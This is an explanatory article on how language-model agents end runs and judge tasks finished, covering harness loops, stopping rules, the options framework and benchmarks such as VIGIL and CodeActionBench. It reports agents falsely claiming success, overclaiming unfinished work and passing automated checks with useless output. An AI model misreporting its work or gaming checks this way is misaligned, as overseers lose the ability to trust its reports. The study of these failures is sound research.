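# How language-model agents decide that a subtask or a whole task is finished

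## How an agent's run comes to an end

A language model takes in text and produces more text, but it cannot open a file or run a program on its own. A language-model agent is such a model running in a loop. In each round, the model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. These agents write software, fill in web forms and control robots, sometimes over hundreds of rounds.

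A single reply ends when the model stops generating text. The agent's loop has no such built-in end, so it needs a separate way to stop. The work is incomplete if the loop stops too early, but running it too long wastes money, and the agent may undo correct work.

A run is one attempt at a task, from the first instruction to the last step, and the trajectory is the record of the run. The harness is the software around the model. It runs the loop, executes the actions, and can end or extend the run.

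### The loop, step by step

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the documentation for a kit that lets programmers build on the company's coding agent Claude Code, describes the cycle in five steps. The harness first gathers a prompt made up of the user's request, standing instructions, tool descriptions and any earlier conversation. The model responds with text, tool calls (structured requests for actions such as reading a file or running a command), or both. The harness executes the calls and feeds the results back to the model. This repeats until the model responds without a tool call. The harness then returns the final text, along with the cost and the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

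Anthropic illustrates the cycle with a request to fix the failing tests for one file. The agent runs the test suite and gets three failures. It reads the source file and the test file, edits the source, and runs the tests again, and all three pass. It then reports the fix in a sentence of plain text. The harness ends the run because this response contains no tool call. It never compares the test results with the request, so it would also have ended the run if the model had written that sentence before running any test.

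Other harnesses divide the cycle differently but still branch between calling a tool and finishing. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents, the harness has a "decide" phase that routes each model output either to final delivery or to a tool. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) applies the same convention to robots but limits the model to one tool call per turn, because the consequences of a physical action are hard to predict. A response without a tool call ends the task, and its text reports the outcome.

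### What can end a run

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to let users of a company's web application export their reports as CSV, a plain-text table format that spreadsheet programs can open. The agent splits the job into three pieces: a server endpoint (an address that returns a report's rows as CSV when a browser requests them), a button on the report page that makes the request, and automated tests. The agent's run can end in seven ways.

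In the simplest ending, shown in Anthropic's example, the agent replies in text without calling a tool, and the harness stops. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same rule in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The closing message may be an answer or a follow-up question, and the main product of the run is often the files the agent has changed. The CSV run might therefore end with a report that the export button is in place, or with a question about whether archived reports belong in the file, and in both cases control returns to the user.

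OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, has one status for a finished task and another for an agent that is stuck in a loop or unable to proceed. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, read its source code and found that a text reply without a tool call sets the finished status, while a separate detector assigns the stuck one. An agent that stops after writing only the endpoint therefore gets the same status as one that built the whole feature.

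Builders can require an explicit stop action so that an agent can talk without ending its run. In Hugging Face's smolagents framework, the agent has to call a specific tool to submit its final answer. CAMEL, another framework, checks the generated text for a fixed phrase that marks the task as done. Models do not reliably produce such signals. When Wang and colleagues ran eight deployed models through 12 scenarios with a text marker as the stop signal, 22.7% of runs stopped because the marker was missing, and task completion was 13.0 percentage points lower than under the no-tool-call rule. Under that rule, 45.5% of runs stalled because the agent spoke when it should have acted. The marker runs also included extra reporting instructions, so the 13-point gap can't be attributed to the stop signal alone.

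Both of these endings depend on a signal from the model, and most frameworks work this way. Wang and colleagues surveyed 17 widely used frameworks and found that 13 use something the model generates to determine when to stop, three determine it in their own code, and one has documentation that does not make clear which method it uses. The sample is not random, so the proportions describe only those 17, but it includes the kits that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish.

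The third way a run can end is by passing a completion check. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, Roitman (2026) puts this check inside the loop. After every action, the harness tests the state of the work against the goal and ends the run if it passes. For the CSV job, the check might be a program that requests the endpoint and inspects the file it returns. Roitman counts this as the only successful way for a run to end, a stricter rule than most of the surveyed frameworks apply. The drawback is that someone has to write a check for each task. A harness can also wait to run the check until the agent tries to stop. Anthropic's kit supports this with a "Stop" hook, which runs the builder's own code when the agent finishes and can validate the result. The robot harness provides evaluation as a tool but does not leave its use to the model's discretion.

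The remaining four endings can happen whatever state the work is in. A run stops when it exhausts its budget, which may limit steps, tokens, time, money or tool calls. It can also stop because a detector finds no progress. According to Roitman, such detectors look for several identical outputs in a row, a recurring error message, a score that has stopped improving, or edits that shrink towards nothing. If the CSV agent hit the same import error on three consecutive attempts, the detector would halt it and hand the problem to a person. A run also ends when it hits a fatal error, one that retrying can't fix, such as the agent lacking credentials for the database.

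Lastly, a person can interrupt a run. Anthropic's kit gives a cancelled request the same error label as a failed call to the model. OpenAI's developer guide, *Running agents*, counts turn limits and tool errors as failures but treats a request for human approval as an expected pause, after which the same run resumes from the same state. If the CSV agent needs permission to alter the database, its run pauses until the developer answers and then resumes.

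Whoever reads the result needs to know how the run ended. *MANTA* (2026), a system of cooperating agents, records a typed reason for every abnormal exit. When the budget or time runs out, its harness also forces one last reply without tools to get a best-effort answer. Anthropic distinguishes success, two kinds of exhausted limit, execution errors, and failure to produce output in a required format. In that scheme, "success" means that the model ended the run normally, so the CSV run would count as a success even if the exported file didn't open.

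### Subtasks and parent goals

The endpoint, the button and the tests are subtasks, and the export feature is their parent goal. Each subtask needs its own ending so that the agent moves on to the next one. An agent with no criterion for a finished endpoint cannot tell when to begin the button. It may build a button that calls an endpoint that does not respond yet, or keep refining the endpoint while using up its budget.

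Each piece also has its own criterion for being finished. The endpoint is finished when a request for a known report returns the right rows in valid CSV, and the button is finished when clicking it in the browser downloads that file. The criterion for the tests is harder to define, since they should pass on the working feature and fail on a broken one.

Within a single run, a subtask may be just an entry in a plan. Codex gives the model a tool for updating its plan, and Claude Code has tools for creating and updating tasks. The agent marks an entry complete and continues in the same loop, so it can move from the endpoint to the button without any of the seven endings occurring.

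The other arrangement gives each subtask to a sub-agent with its own conversation and loop, and each sub-agent's run can end in any of the seven ways. Roitman sketches a nightly job in which an outer loop picks out problems in a code repository and starts an inner loop for each, with its own goal, tests and limit of 20 steps. An inner loop can fail without stopping the others. In *MANTA*, when tool failures trip an agent's circuit breaker, the system loses that agent's contribution, but the other agents continue.

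The parent agent may see little of what a sub-agent did. In Anthropic's kit, the parent receives only the sub-agent's final response, as the result of a tool call. It may therefore read that the endpoint works without seeing the test output. The parent goal can also remain unmet even if all three subtasks end properly, for example if the button calls the wrong address.

### Two earlier accounts of stopping

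Miller, Galanter and Pribram (1960), in *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, included the ending of an activity in a general theory of action. They argued against the view that learned behaviour is built on a simple reflex arc, in which a stimulus triggers a response. In its place they proposed a unit with four steps: test, operate, test, exit. The organism compares the present state with the one it wants, acts to reduce the difference, and compares again, repeating until the difference is gone. The same test therefore determines whether the organism acts again or exits.

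The book's opening chapter, *Images and Plans*, describes someone who decides while brushing their teeth to answer a pile of letters after lunch. They don't list the smaller acts, such as checking a fact or finding a stamp, but do each one when the situation calls for it. In test-operate-test-exit terms, the job ends when they check the desk and find no unanswered letters. Answering each letter is a smaller unit within that job, and it ends when the envelope drops into the mailbox.

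Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave the ending of a subtask a mathematical form. They worked in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from numerical rewards which action to take in each state of its environment. They wanted the program to choose among longer courses of action in the same way as among single steps, and they named these courses options. An option consists of:

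- an initiation set I, the states in which the option may start;
- a policy π, which gives the probability of each action in each state;
- a termination condition β, which gives for each state a probability between 0 and 1 that the option ends there.

The program takes an action under π and arrives in a new state s. With probability β(s) the option ends; otherwise π supplies the next action, and the same draw takes place in the state after that. Along a path of states s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, the chance that the option ends exactly on arrival at sₖ is therefore

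(1 − β(s₁)) × (1 − β(s₂)) × … × (1 − β(sₖ₋₁)) × β(sₖ).

One of the paper's examples is opening a door. The option can start only where there is a door, its policy covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and its termination condition is met when the door is open. If β is 0 while the door is shut and 1 once it is open, the option ends exactly when the door opens.

A subtask can end without succeeding. For a robot docking with its battery charger, β can equal 1 when the robot has docked and also when the charger is out of sight, where the docking policy no longer applies. The CSV agent's endpoint subtask could end because the endpoint works or because the agent finds it has no access to the report data. In both cases, a higher-level policy then picks the next option.

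A β that depends only on the current state cannot implement a timeout, because it does not depend on how long the option has been running. Sutton and colleagues therefore also allow semi-Markov options, whose termination condition may depend on everything that has happened since the option began. Budgets and no-progress detectors are conditions of this kind, since a snapshot of the CSV code does not show how many attempts produced it.

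### When the model has to run the test

In the basic options framework, β takes the environment's state as input. A language-model agent has only the text of its conversation: the request, its own earlier output, and the results of the tools it chose to call. The CSV agent can read that a test command reported no failures and that a file now contains certain lines. If it never opened the report page in a browser, it may have no direct evidence that the button appears there.

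Wang and colleagues treat the state that the environment records as the truth and measure it separately from the history visible to the model. One episode from a telecom support benchmark shows how the two can differ. The task required a connection speed of at least 200 Mbps, but the measured speed was 27.5 Mbps. The model called its stop tool anyway, and the harness ended the run.

An agent can also lose evidence as a run goes on. When a conversation nears the limit of what the model can take in at once, Anthropic's kit replaces older messages with a summary, which may leave out specific instructions from early on. Suppose the developer said at the start that an export must respect each user's access rights. If the summary omits this, the agent will test its work against a version of the request that lacks that requirement.

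The desired state is also less definite. Sutton and colleagues could write β down as a number for every state, whereas the CSV agent has a sentence from a developer and has to work out what would satisfy it. Under the no-tool-call rule, there is still a termination function in their sense, which is the probability, given the conversation so far, that the model's next response contains no tool call. The model's training and prompt determine this function, without anyone writing it down. The application's state affects it only through what appears in the conversation.

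## Being finished, claiming to be finished and stopping

Suppose the CSV agent writes that the export feature is complete, and its run ends. Four separate facts are involved: whether the success condition holds, whether the agent judges that it holds, whether the agent says the task is finished, and whether the agent stops. The success condition is what must be true of the world or the output for the task to count as finished. The agent may also say that the task is not finished, or say nothing about it.

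Being finished, claiming to be finished and stopping are easy to confuse because a single event can involve several of them. Under the no-tool-call rule, the agent's closing message is both its statement and its stop action, and a reader may also take it as proof that the work is done.

The agent's judgement is the hardest of the four to establish, because nobody can observe it directly. The agent's reports are evidence of its judgement, but they can change when the state of the task does not. Wang and colleagues showed this with scripted tasks that had one step unfinished. When they withdrew the tool needed for that step and assigned the step to another system, reports that the task was complete rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine deployed models. The models may have taken "completed" to mean that nothing was left for them to do. The researchers made both changes at once, so the experiment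 can't separate their effects.

Training may also lead agents to claim work they haven't done. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that agents both do the work and report it on easy tasks, but that on harder tasks doing the work takes much more effort than reporting it as done. Training that rewards the appearance of completion would then favour the report. The paper does not test this explanation.

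### Names for the combinations

A completion claim is the agent's statement that the task is, or is not, finished. The table below names outcomes by whether the success condition is met, what the agent claims and whether it stops. The table leaves out the agent's judgement, which has to be inferred.

| Outcome | Success condition | Completion claim | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct finish | Holds | Finished | Stops |
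| False success | Does not hold | Finished | Usually stops |
| Honest failure | Does not hold | Not finished | Stops |
| Underclaiming | Holds | Not finished | Stops or carries on |
| Premature stop | Does not hold, but the agent could still make progress | Either, or none | Stops |
| Overrun | Holds, or can no longer be met | Either, or none | Carries on |

Two of these terms can apply to the same run. If the CSV agent stops after writing the endpoint but before adding the button, the run is a premature stop. It is also a false success if the agent reports that the whole feature works, or an honest failure if it reports that the button is missing.

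*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a real run in which an agent stopped early but reported its progress honestly. The agent, which used the model Qwen3.7-Max, had a research task with several stages. It wrote a hypothesis, reported that it had completed the ideation stage, and stopped after about 65 seconds, ready for its "next instruction". It had not run any experiments, but a check for false claims would have passed the run.

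Giving up is only premature if the goal can still be reached. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) defines reachability with an indicator R. R(e) is 1 if some finite sequence of actions leads from environment state e to a goal state, and 0 otherwise. An action loses the goal if R is 1 before it and 0 after it. If the CSV agent irretrievably deleted the only copy of the report data, R would drop to 0. An honest failure would then be the right ending, and any further work would be overrun. An agent may be unable to work out R during its run. R also does not depend on the budget, so a goal a million steps away still counts as reachable.

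Published labels do not always match these names. In *MobileBench-OL* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, "early termination" means that the agent reports an unfinished task as finished, which is listed as false success in the table. "Overdue termination" means that the agent completes the task but keeps operating until the step limit. All other unsuccessful runs are labeled "failure", so an agent that reports after three steps that it cannot finish gets the same label as one that is still working at the limit.

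The distinction affects which remedy is worth trying. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long patient-advocacy cases, 744 of 1,053 incomplete runs ended because the agent called its finish tool with required work unfinished. Only 219 reached the action limit. All 87 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's incomplete runs ended before the limit, so raising it is unlikely to help that model.

### Hard cases

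*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to turn on a lamp. The agent turns it on, fails to recognise that the task is complete, and keeps moving around the house, which is an example of overrun. If the budget then runs out, many benchmarks record the same failure as for an agent that never found the lamp.

Overrun can also destroy the result. According to *Atomic-to-Compositional Generalization for Mobile Agents with A New Benchmark and Scheduling System* (2025), the phone agent OS-Atlas may respond to an instruction to turn on Bluetooth by clicking the switch repeatedly, turning it on and off. *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of desktop agents for blind users, reports an agent that created a new sheet in Excel, did not signal that it was done, and kept adding sheets. In both cases the agent met the success condition and then broke it, so the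 row that applies depends on when someone checks.

Research on navigation has long used a second score to catch such cases. *Towards Embodied Air-Ground Cooperative Object Search* (2026) counts an "oracle success" if the ground vehicle ever reaches a position from which it could confirm the target, whatever the final verdict. Subtracting the ordinary success rate from the oracle success rate gives the share of episodes that reached such a position but ended without a correct confirmation. *Learning to Map for Active Semantic Goal Navigation* (2021) replaced an agent's stop decision with an oracle that stopped it within the required distance of the target. Success rose significantly, which suggests that the agent had been choosing good positions but failing to recognise them.

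An agent can mistake attempting an action for completing it. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), two agents, one using Gemini 4 and the other DeepSeek, had to sit on a couch. Each issued the "sit" command, declared itself seated and stopped, the first after 44 rounds and the second after 70. A hidden check showed that neither was seated, so both runs were false successes.

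A correct result reached by luck goes in the top row of the table. If an agent has to report whether a microwave is open and says "closed" without looking, it will be right whenever the microwave is closed. The outcome is the same as if the agent had inspected it carefully. An evaluator could detect the guess by repeating the task with the door open, or by checking the trajectory to see whether the agent looked.

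Some runs fit none of the named rows. *EmbodiedExploreGym* (2026) describes an agent that had to inspect some facilities and submit a report. It used its remaining rounds to move in for closer views and reached the 100-round limit without submitting anything. This resembles overrun, but the task was neither finished nor hopeless when the agent hit the limit.

Where a run belongs in the table also depends on what the success condition includes. *Harness as a Language* (2026) examined tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, where the agent has to perform an action and then call a completion tool without giving an answer. Under one prompt, many agents put a report into that call, and the benchmark failed them automatically. In 14.9% of all tasks, this was the only reason the agent failed. Those runs finished correctly but were graded wrongly if the success condition covers only the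 state of the apps, and were unsuccessful if it also covers the form of the submission. With a clearer description, only one of 1,251 agents put a report into the call.

### VIGIL: separate scores for the work and the report

In May 2026 Chen and colleagues published VIGIL, a benchmark that scores the state of the world separately from the agent's final report. They ran 20 models on the same 1,000 episodes in simulated houses. At each step the agent receives one colour image from its own viewpoint. It can move, look up or down, act on an object by pointing to a pixel, or report. It has no map. It also isn't told whether an action worked, because it could then give a correct final report just by repeating what it was told.

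The episodes fall into eight families of 125 each. Four are short tests of a single skill: pointing to a visible object, approaching one, finding one that is out of view, and identifying whether an object is on, off, open or closed. The other four combine skills, such as finding an object and then using it, or clearing an obstacle first. Budgets range from 5 to 40 steps.

The agent can end an episode only by submitting a report with a status, such as "success", "fail" or "closed", and a short justification. The harness ends the episode if the agent runs out of steps or takes too many invalid actions. A fixed rule then compares the status with the simulator's hidden state.

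For a run τ with final state s_T and final action a_T, the two scores are:

- W(τ) = 1 if s_T satisfies the task's goal condition, and 0 otherwise;
- B(τ) = 1 if s_T satisfies the goal condition, a_T is a report, and the report matches s_T, and 0 otherwise.

W measures world completion and B measures benchmark success. Averaged over all episodes, W − B is the share in which the agent left the world in the required state but did not end with a correct report. The lamp agent that keeps moving until its budget runs out has W = 1 and B = 0. An agent that fails and reports "fail" scores 0 on both, because B requires the goal to be met even though the matching rule counts that report as correct.

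Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B had similar W scores (40.4% and 39.9%), but their B scores were 37.1% and 17.4%, mainly because InternVL3.5-38B often failed to submit a final report. It met the goal condition in 399 episodes, but submitted no report in 201 of them and a wrong one in another 24. Doubao-Seed-1.8 met the goal condition in 404 episodes, and submitted no report in 17 and a wrong one in 16.

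When InternVL3.5-38B met the goal condition but didn't report it, the model mostly kept issuing navigation commands, so it does not seem to have been about to report. When the ten models that Chen and colleagues studied in detail did report correctly, they took an average of 0.9 to 1.9 steps to do so after first meeting the goal.

A model with a small gap can still make unreliable reports. The gap can never exceed W, so a model that rarely reaches the goal can only have a small one. Claude Sonnet 4 had a gap of 4.1 points, but its W was 25.2% and it submitted false reports in 69.9% of episodes. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a gap of 1.3 points, with a W of 57.7% and a false-report rate of 24.6%. Chen and colleagues therefore read the gap together with the rates of false and missing reports.

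Depending on the model, 65% to 88% of false reports of success came when the agent had made no measurable progress at all. The model may have misread the scene, or it may have used the report as a default way to end the task, but the data don't show which.

In another analysis relevant to the problem of luck, Chen and colleagues rescored the recorded runs as if every one had ended with a report of "success". This fixed answer fails all the episodes that ask for an object's state, yet it would have raised InternVL3.5-38B's B from 17.4% to 29.1% and Qwen3-VL-32B's from 18.9% to 28.9%. The other eight models scored higher with their own reports than with the fixed answer, so those reports carried some information about the task.

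The results do not seem to depend on the prompt's warnings against claiming success from appearances alone. When Chen and colleagues removed these warnings for 20 open-weight configurations, W changed by at most 3.5 points and B by at most 4.8. However, all the runs used the same simulator and interface, and the mandatory report may expose errors that a plain stop action would leave hidden.

### What action feedback did not repair

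An agent might fail to report completion because it wastes its budget walking into obstacles. To test this, Chen and colleagues added two true-or-false signals after each action. One showed whether the agent had tried to use an object from too far away, and the other showed whether something had blocked its path. Neither showed whether the task was complete.

Four models improved substantially on both scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 13.9 points in W and 13.0 in B, and Doubao-Seed-1.8 gained 12.1 and 12.6. Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B each gained 12.1 points in B. These models already tended to report correctly when they reached a goal, so reaching more goals also raised their benchmark success.

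The other six gained at most 3.0 points in B:

- **InternVL3.5-38B** ran into obstacles less often, with blocked moves falling from 11.94 to 7.38 per episode. Its rate of missing reports hardly changed, and B rose by only 1.5 points.
- **GPT-5.4** gained 4.5 points in W but 2.3 in B, and it still submitted false reports in more than half of episodes.
- **Claude Sonnet 4** submitted fewer false reports, down by 23.0 points, but ran out of steps without reporting more often, up by 8.5. B rose by 0.9 points.

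The InternVL3.5-38B result is the strongest evidence that meeting a goal and reporting it are separate abilities. The model already had 201 episodes in which it had met the goal and needed only to report it, and easier navigation did not lead it to report more often. The evidence is weaker for models whose W barely rose, since they had few new successes to report.

Direct information about whether an action worked may help more. *SCOPER* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 870 simulated household tasks, in which the agent succeeds only if it stops with the goal met. Telling agents whether their last action had worked raised success rates by 6.8 to 12.4 percentage points. Without that information, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, had a success rate of 42.1%, compared with 95.4% for humans. Depending on the model, 30% to 55% of failed episodes ended because the agent stopped too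 early, and the rest ended because it used up its budget.

### Completion claims by newer models

*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, September 2026) compares completion claims with outcomes for more recent models. Agents control a simulated two-armed robot by calling tools or writing short programs. They attempt each of the 25 tasks, such as stacking blocks and opening a microwave, three times. To end an attempt, the agent calls a "done" tool and states whether it succeeded. A hidden verifier checks whether the attempt actually succeeded, and the agent is never shown the result.

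They tested nine combinations of model and harness. The table gives the claims for the three most successful, with 75 attempts each.

| | GPT-6 Astra, Codex | Claude Opus 5, reference harness | Claude Opus 5, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Successful attempts** | **55** | **37** | **34** |
| Claimed success | 54 | 36 | 30 |
| Claimed failure (underclaiming) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Made no claim | 0 | 1 | 3 |
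| **Failed attempts** | **20** | **38** | **41** |
| Claimed failure (honest failure) | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Claimed success (false success) | 3 | 13 | 11 |
| Made no claim | 3 | 11 | 18 |

All three recognised most of their successes, and differed more in how they reported their failures. GPT-6 Astra correctly reported 70.0% of its failed attempts as failures, compared with 36.8% and 29.3% for the two Claude Opus 5 configurations. It falsely claimed success in 15.0% of failed attempts, compared with 34.2% and 26.8%.

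Every attempt in this table without a claim ended at a limit on tool calls or simulated time. Lyu and colleagues count these attempts separately from wrong claims because the agent's final judgement is unknown. The distinction matters most for weaker configurations. Claude Sonnet 5 made only one false success claim in 75 attempts, but this is little evidence of reliability because it made no claim in 70 of them. Across all nine configurations, 345 of 491 failed attempts ended without a claim.

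Excluding the silent attempts, Claude Opus 5 correctly reported 52% of its failures in both harnesses (14 of 27 in the reference harness and 12 of 23 in Claude Code). Its lower overall rate in Claude Code therefore comes from more cut-offs rather than less accurate claims. GPT-6 Astra correctly reported 14 of 17 failures, or 82%. These samples are small, and the agents might have made less accurate claims in the attempts that were cut off.

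The instructions state each goal without the verifier's exact thresholds, so some false successes may be near misses. An agent could place an object roughly where the task requires and reasonably report that it has finished, but still fail the verifier's check.

Underclaiming was rare here, with two cases among 184 successes, but common in Wang and colleagues' telecom tests. In those tests, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled the task's stage correctly at only 48% to 64% of checkpoints after completion, and every wrong label named an earlier stage. One likely reason for the difference is that the robot agents made their claim when they had decided to end the attempt, whereas the telecom agents had to label every message to the customer, sometimes before the customer had confirmed that the problem was solved.

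### Defining the stopping errors from the trajectory

Both VIGIL and the robot benchmark can use a simulator's hidden state, but a developer who wants to know why a deployed agent failed may have only its trajectory. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines stopping errors for that situation. Its tool, AgentScope, turns a trajectory into a graph of steps and has a language model answer narrow yes-or-no questions about it.

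For premature termination, let H be the whole conversation history and endReq(H) the requirements for ending that the tool extracts from it, including any required format. Let output_last be the output of the last step. Then:

premature termination = not goalMet(output_last, endReq(H))

For missed termination, let N_output be the set of steps that deliver a final output, and N_post the agent's steps after one such step, n_f. Then:

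missed termination = for some n_f in N_output, |N_post| > 0 and continued(n_f, N_post)

|N_post| is the number of later steps. The language model determines whether the output meets the requirements (`goalMet`) and whether the agent kept reasoning or calling tools after its final answer (`continued`).

Both definitions use the trajectory rather than the state of the world, so they can classify a run differently from the table of outcomes. A CSV agent that describes a complete feature may satisfy goalMet even if the download is broken. An agent that stops because it has no access to the database counts as terminating prematurely, even if it could do nothing more. The lamp agent never delivers a final output, so there is no n_f and the formula does not count a missed termination. Bi and colleagues' verbal definition, "continues executing steps beyond task completion", does cover this case.

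AgentScope was tested on 303 trajectories with deliberately introduced failures of ten kinds, including both stopping errors. It identified the right kind in 42% to 46% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it had the task's solution. A single language model reading the whole trajectory did so in 18% to 21%. The test for premature termination also relies on requirements stated in the conversation, and the developer's request for a CSV export contains very few.

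## Explicit success conditions

An explicit success condition defines, before the run starts, what would satisfy the developer's request for a CSV export. It is a predicate, a statement that is true or false of any given state of the world. If G is the predicate and s_T is the state at the end of the run, then G(s_T) is 1 if the task counts as finished and 0 if it does not.

### The three parts of a condition

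Claude Code has a `/goal` command, which keeps the agent working until a second model judges that a condition holds. Anthropic advises users to write such conditions in three parts: a measurable end state, a stated check that proves it, and constraints on what must not change along the way. For the CSV job, they might be:

- End state: a user who can open a report can also download it as a CSV file with the same rows.
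- Check: a script signs in as a test user, downloads three known reports through the button, and compares their rows with the database.
- Constraints: the existing tests still pass, the structure of the database is the same as before, and nobody can export a report that they cannot open.

Passing a check is only evidence that the task has reached the end state the developer wants. If three reports download correctly, the export probably works, but it could still fail on a fourth report with an unusual character in its title.

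Checking constraints also requires more information than the final state provides. Checking whether the database structure has changed requires a record of the starting state s_0, so the condition becomes G(s_0, s_T). An agent could break a rule such as "never run a test against the live database" without leaving a trace in either state, in which case only the trajectory would show the violation.

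OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*, a guide to a similar feature, adds boundaries on which files and tools the agent may use, a policy for choosing the next attempt, and a rule for when to stop and report that no defensible path remains. In one of its examples, the agent must bring an online shop's checkout latency below 120 milliseconds for 95% of requests while keeping the correctness tests passing. The agent has not finished if it only cuts this latency from 180 to 135 milliseconds, or if it reaches 110 milliseconds but a correctness test now fails. If the benchmark won't run, the agent can't tell whether the condition holds and must report that instead of declaring success.

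### What "finished" means for different goals

The CSV export is a goal that the agent has to reach once, and the run is finished when the condition holds at the end. The phone agent that kept switching Bluetooth on and off shows why it isn't enough for the condition to have held earlier in the run.

A goal such as "keep the export working" must stay true throughout a period. From time 0 to time H, it requires G(s_t) = 1 at every time t, so checking a single state can't show that it has been met. The work is finished only when the period ends, so builders usually divide it into repeated short runs. A nightly run might test the export and repair any fault. If there is no fault, the run should end without changing anything. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) calls this ending a "no-op" and separates it from success.

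The developer also has to specify whether a constraint applies throughout the run or only at its end. An agent that restructures code will often break some tests for a few minutes, and most developers only care that the tests pass at the end. Access rights on a live system have to stay correct throughout the run, because one minute of exposure can leak a report.

When the goal is to find information, the agent may not need to change anything. Suppose the developer asks which customers have reports too large to export. The agent is finished when it has an answer supported by enough evidence, so the success condition has to specify which records to search and how much evidence is enough. It should also let the agent answer that the records are not enough to answer the question.

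OpenAI describes a case in which Codex tried to reproduce *Deep Hedging*, a finance paper by Buehler, Gonon, Teichmann and Wood on trading strategies learned by neural networks. The goal was to produce the strongest reproduction that the available materials allowed, and a report separating reproduced results, approximations, blocked claims and remaining uncertainty. Codex rebuilt the pricing calculations, matched a reference price, and trained new strategies. It could not replay the original experiments exactly, because the paper does not supply the random seeds, the training data generated from them, or the saved models. If the condition had been "reproduce the paper", nobody could have said whether the run was finished, but Codex could meet the actual condition without overstating what it had found.

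A goal of improving a quantity, such as "make the export faster", has no natural end, since the export could always be a little faster. There are three common ways to give it one:

- Set a threshold, as in OpenAI's latency example. The goal then becomes one that the agent has to reach once.
- Stop when gains run out, for instance after five attempts in a row that each save less than 1% of the time. This shows only that the agent's recent ideas have stopped working, and a different approach might still save half the time.
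- Spend a fixed budget and keep the best version found. The agent still has to show that this version works and passes the correctness tests, because running out of budget proves neither.

Some goals have no reproducible check. Macedo's example is "write a Nobel-worthy novel", which he considers unsuitable for an unattended loop. These goals need other methods, such as rubrics or criteria that agents negotiate before the work begins.

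### Conditions that accept bad work or reject good work

The written condition rarely matches the user's purpose exactly. A condition is sufficient if every result that meets it serves the purpose, and necessary if every result that serves the purpose meets it. A condition that isn't sufficient allows some bad work to pass, and one that isn't necessary rejects some good work.

The condition "Clicking the button downloads a file whose name ends in .csv" is necessary for the CSV job, at least if users are to get the file from the button, but it is not sufficient, because an empty file would also pass. MPT Solutions' *Goodhart's Law Just Got a Slash Command* describes a more elaborate case, in which an agent had to build a space shooter game. The agent produced a 960 by 540 pixel canvas containing a triangle, a dot and three pixels of stars, which passed every automated check but was useless.

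The guide that example comes from recommends writing better conditions, with a longer description of what a good game is. MPT Solutions calls this the wrong fix. Longer conditions help when the missing requirement is easy to state, such as "a shot that hits an enemy removes it", but they can't help when the checker has no access to the relevant evidence. *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026) describes a music application that an agent built at Anthropic. The application was well developed, and a second agent tested it by setting the tempo, writing a melody and adding drum tracks, but people who listened to the music found it poor. The testing agent could operate the controls but could not hear the output, so giving it more operations to test would not have exposed the problem.

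The opposite error, scoring a successful run as a failure, appears in OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks. Each task has a human-written script that checks whether the computer reached the expected state. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) audited the scripts' verdicts on 361 tasks attempted by an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5. The scripts scored 55.9% of the runs as successes. Two annotators reviewed all of these runs and found no mistaken passes. Among the runs scored as failures, one annotator found 37 successes and the other found 35, and they agreed on 34.

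Cui and colleagues overruled a script only when both annotators disagreed with it, which happened in 34 runs. Counting those runs as successes would raise the agent's success rate by about nine percentage points, to roughly 65%. About one in five of the recorded failures was actually a success.

Cui and colleagues give three causes, each with an example:

- The script assumed a single route to the goal. One task was to change the language of the Chrome browser to Korean. The agent did so with typed commands instead of the settings menu, and the script rejected the result.
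- The script's list of acceptable outputs was incomplete. The agent had to identify a photograph of Mount Hua and rename the file after the mountain. It chose "Mount Huashan.jpg". The script accepted names such as "Huashan Mountain.jpg", "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Hua.jpg", but not that one.
- The task description was ambiguous. The agent had to add a column to a table that already filled columns A and B. It used column D, while the script looked only at column C.

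The third example is less clear than the other two. Putting the new column in D presumably leaves a gap in the table, which some users would call a mistake. The annotators also knew that the scripts had rejected every run in the second review, which could have influenced them. Cui and colleagues had an interest in the outcome too, since they were testing their own verifier against these labels. Its precision, the share of the runs it passed that had succeeded, was 79.2% by the scripts and 94.0% by the human labels. But the competing verifiers also gained from the correction, and the two annotators disagreed on only four runs, so they were probably not guessing.

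Cui and colleagues found no mistaken passes by the scripts in the runs they audited, which also included those of a weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B. The scripts could still wrongly pass another agent that reaches a state satisfying a script without doing the task.

Adding requirements to a success condition can catch more bad work, but it can also reject good work. If the developer of the CSV export requires the file to match a reference copy byte for byte, an empty file will fail, but so will a correct file that puts quotation marks around every value, even though spreadsheet programs read it as the same table. A better check reads the file as a table and compares its rows with the reference, which tests the data the user needs and ignores how the agent formatted it.

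### Endings other than success

If success is the only ending the harness recognises, an agent that can't succeed has to continue until something interrupts it, or claim a success it hasn't achieved. A well-written success condition therefore comes with other named endings. Macedo lists success, no-op, blocked, stalled and exhausted. The table applies these to the CSV job and adds three more.

| Ending | What happened | What has to happen next |
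|---|---|---|
| Success | The check ran and passed | The developer reviews the work |
| No-op | The application already had a working export | Nothing |
| Waiting for the user | The agent asked whether to include archived reports | The developer answers |
| Blocked | The agent has no credentials for the database | Someone grants access |
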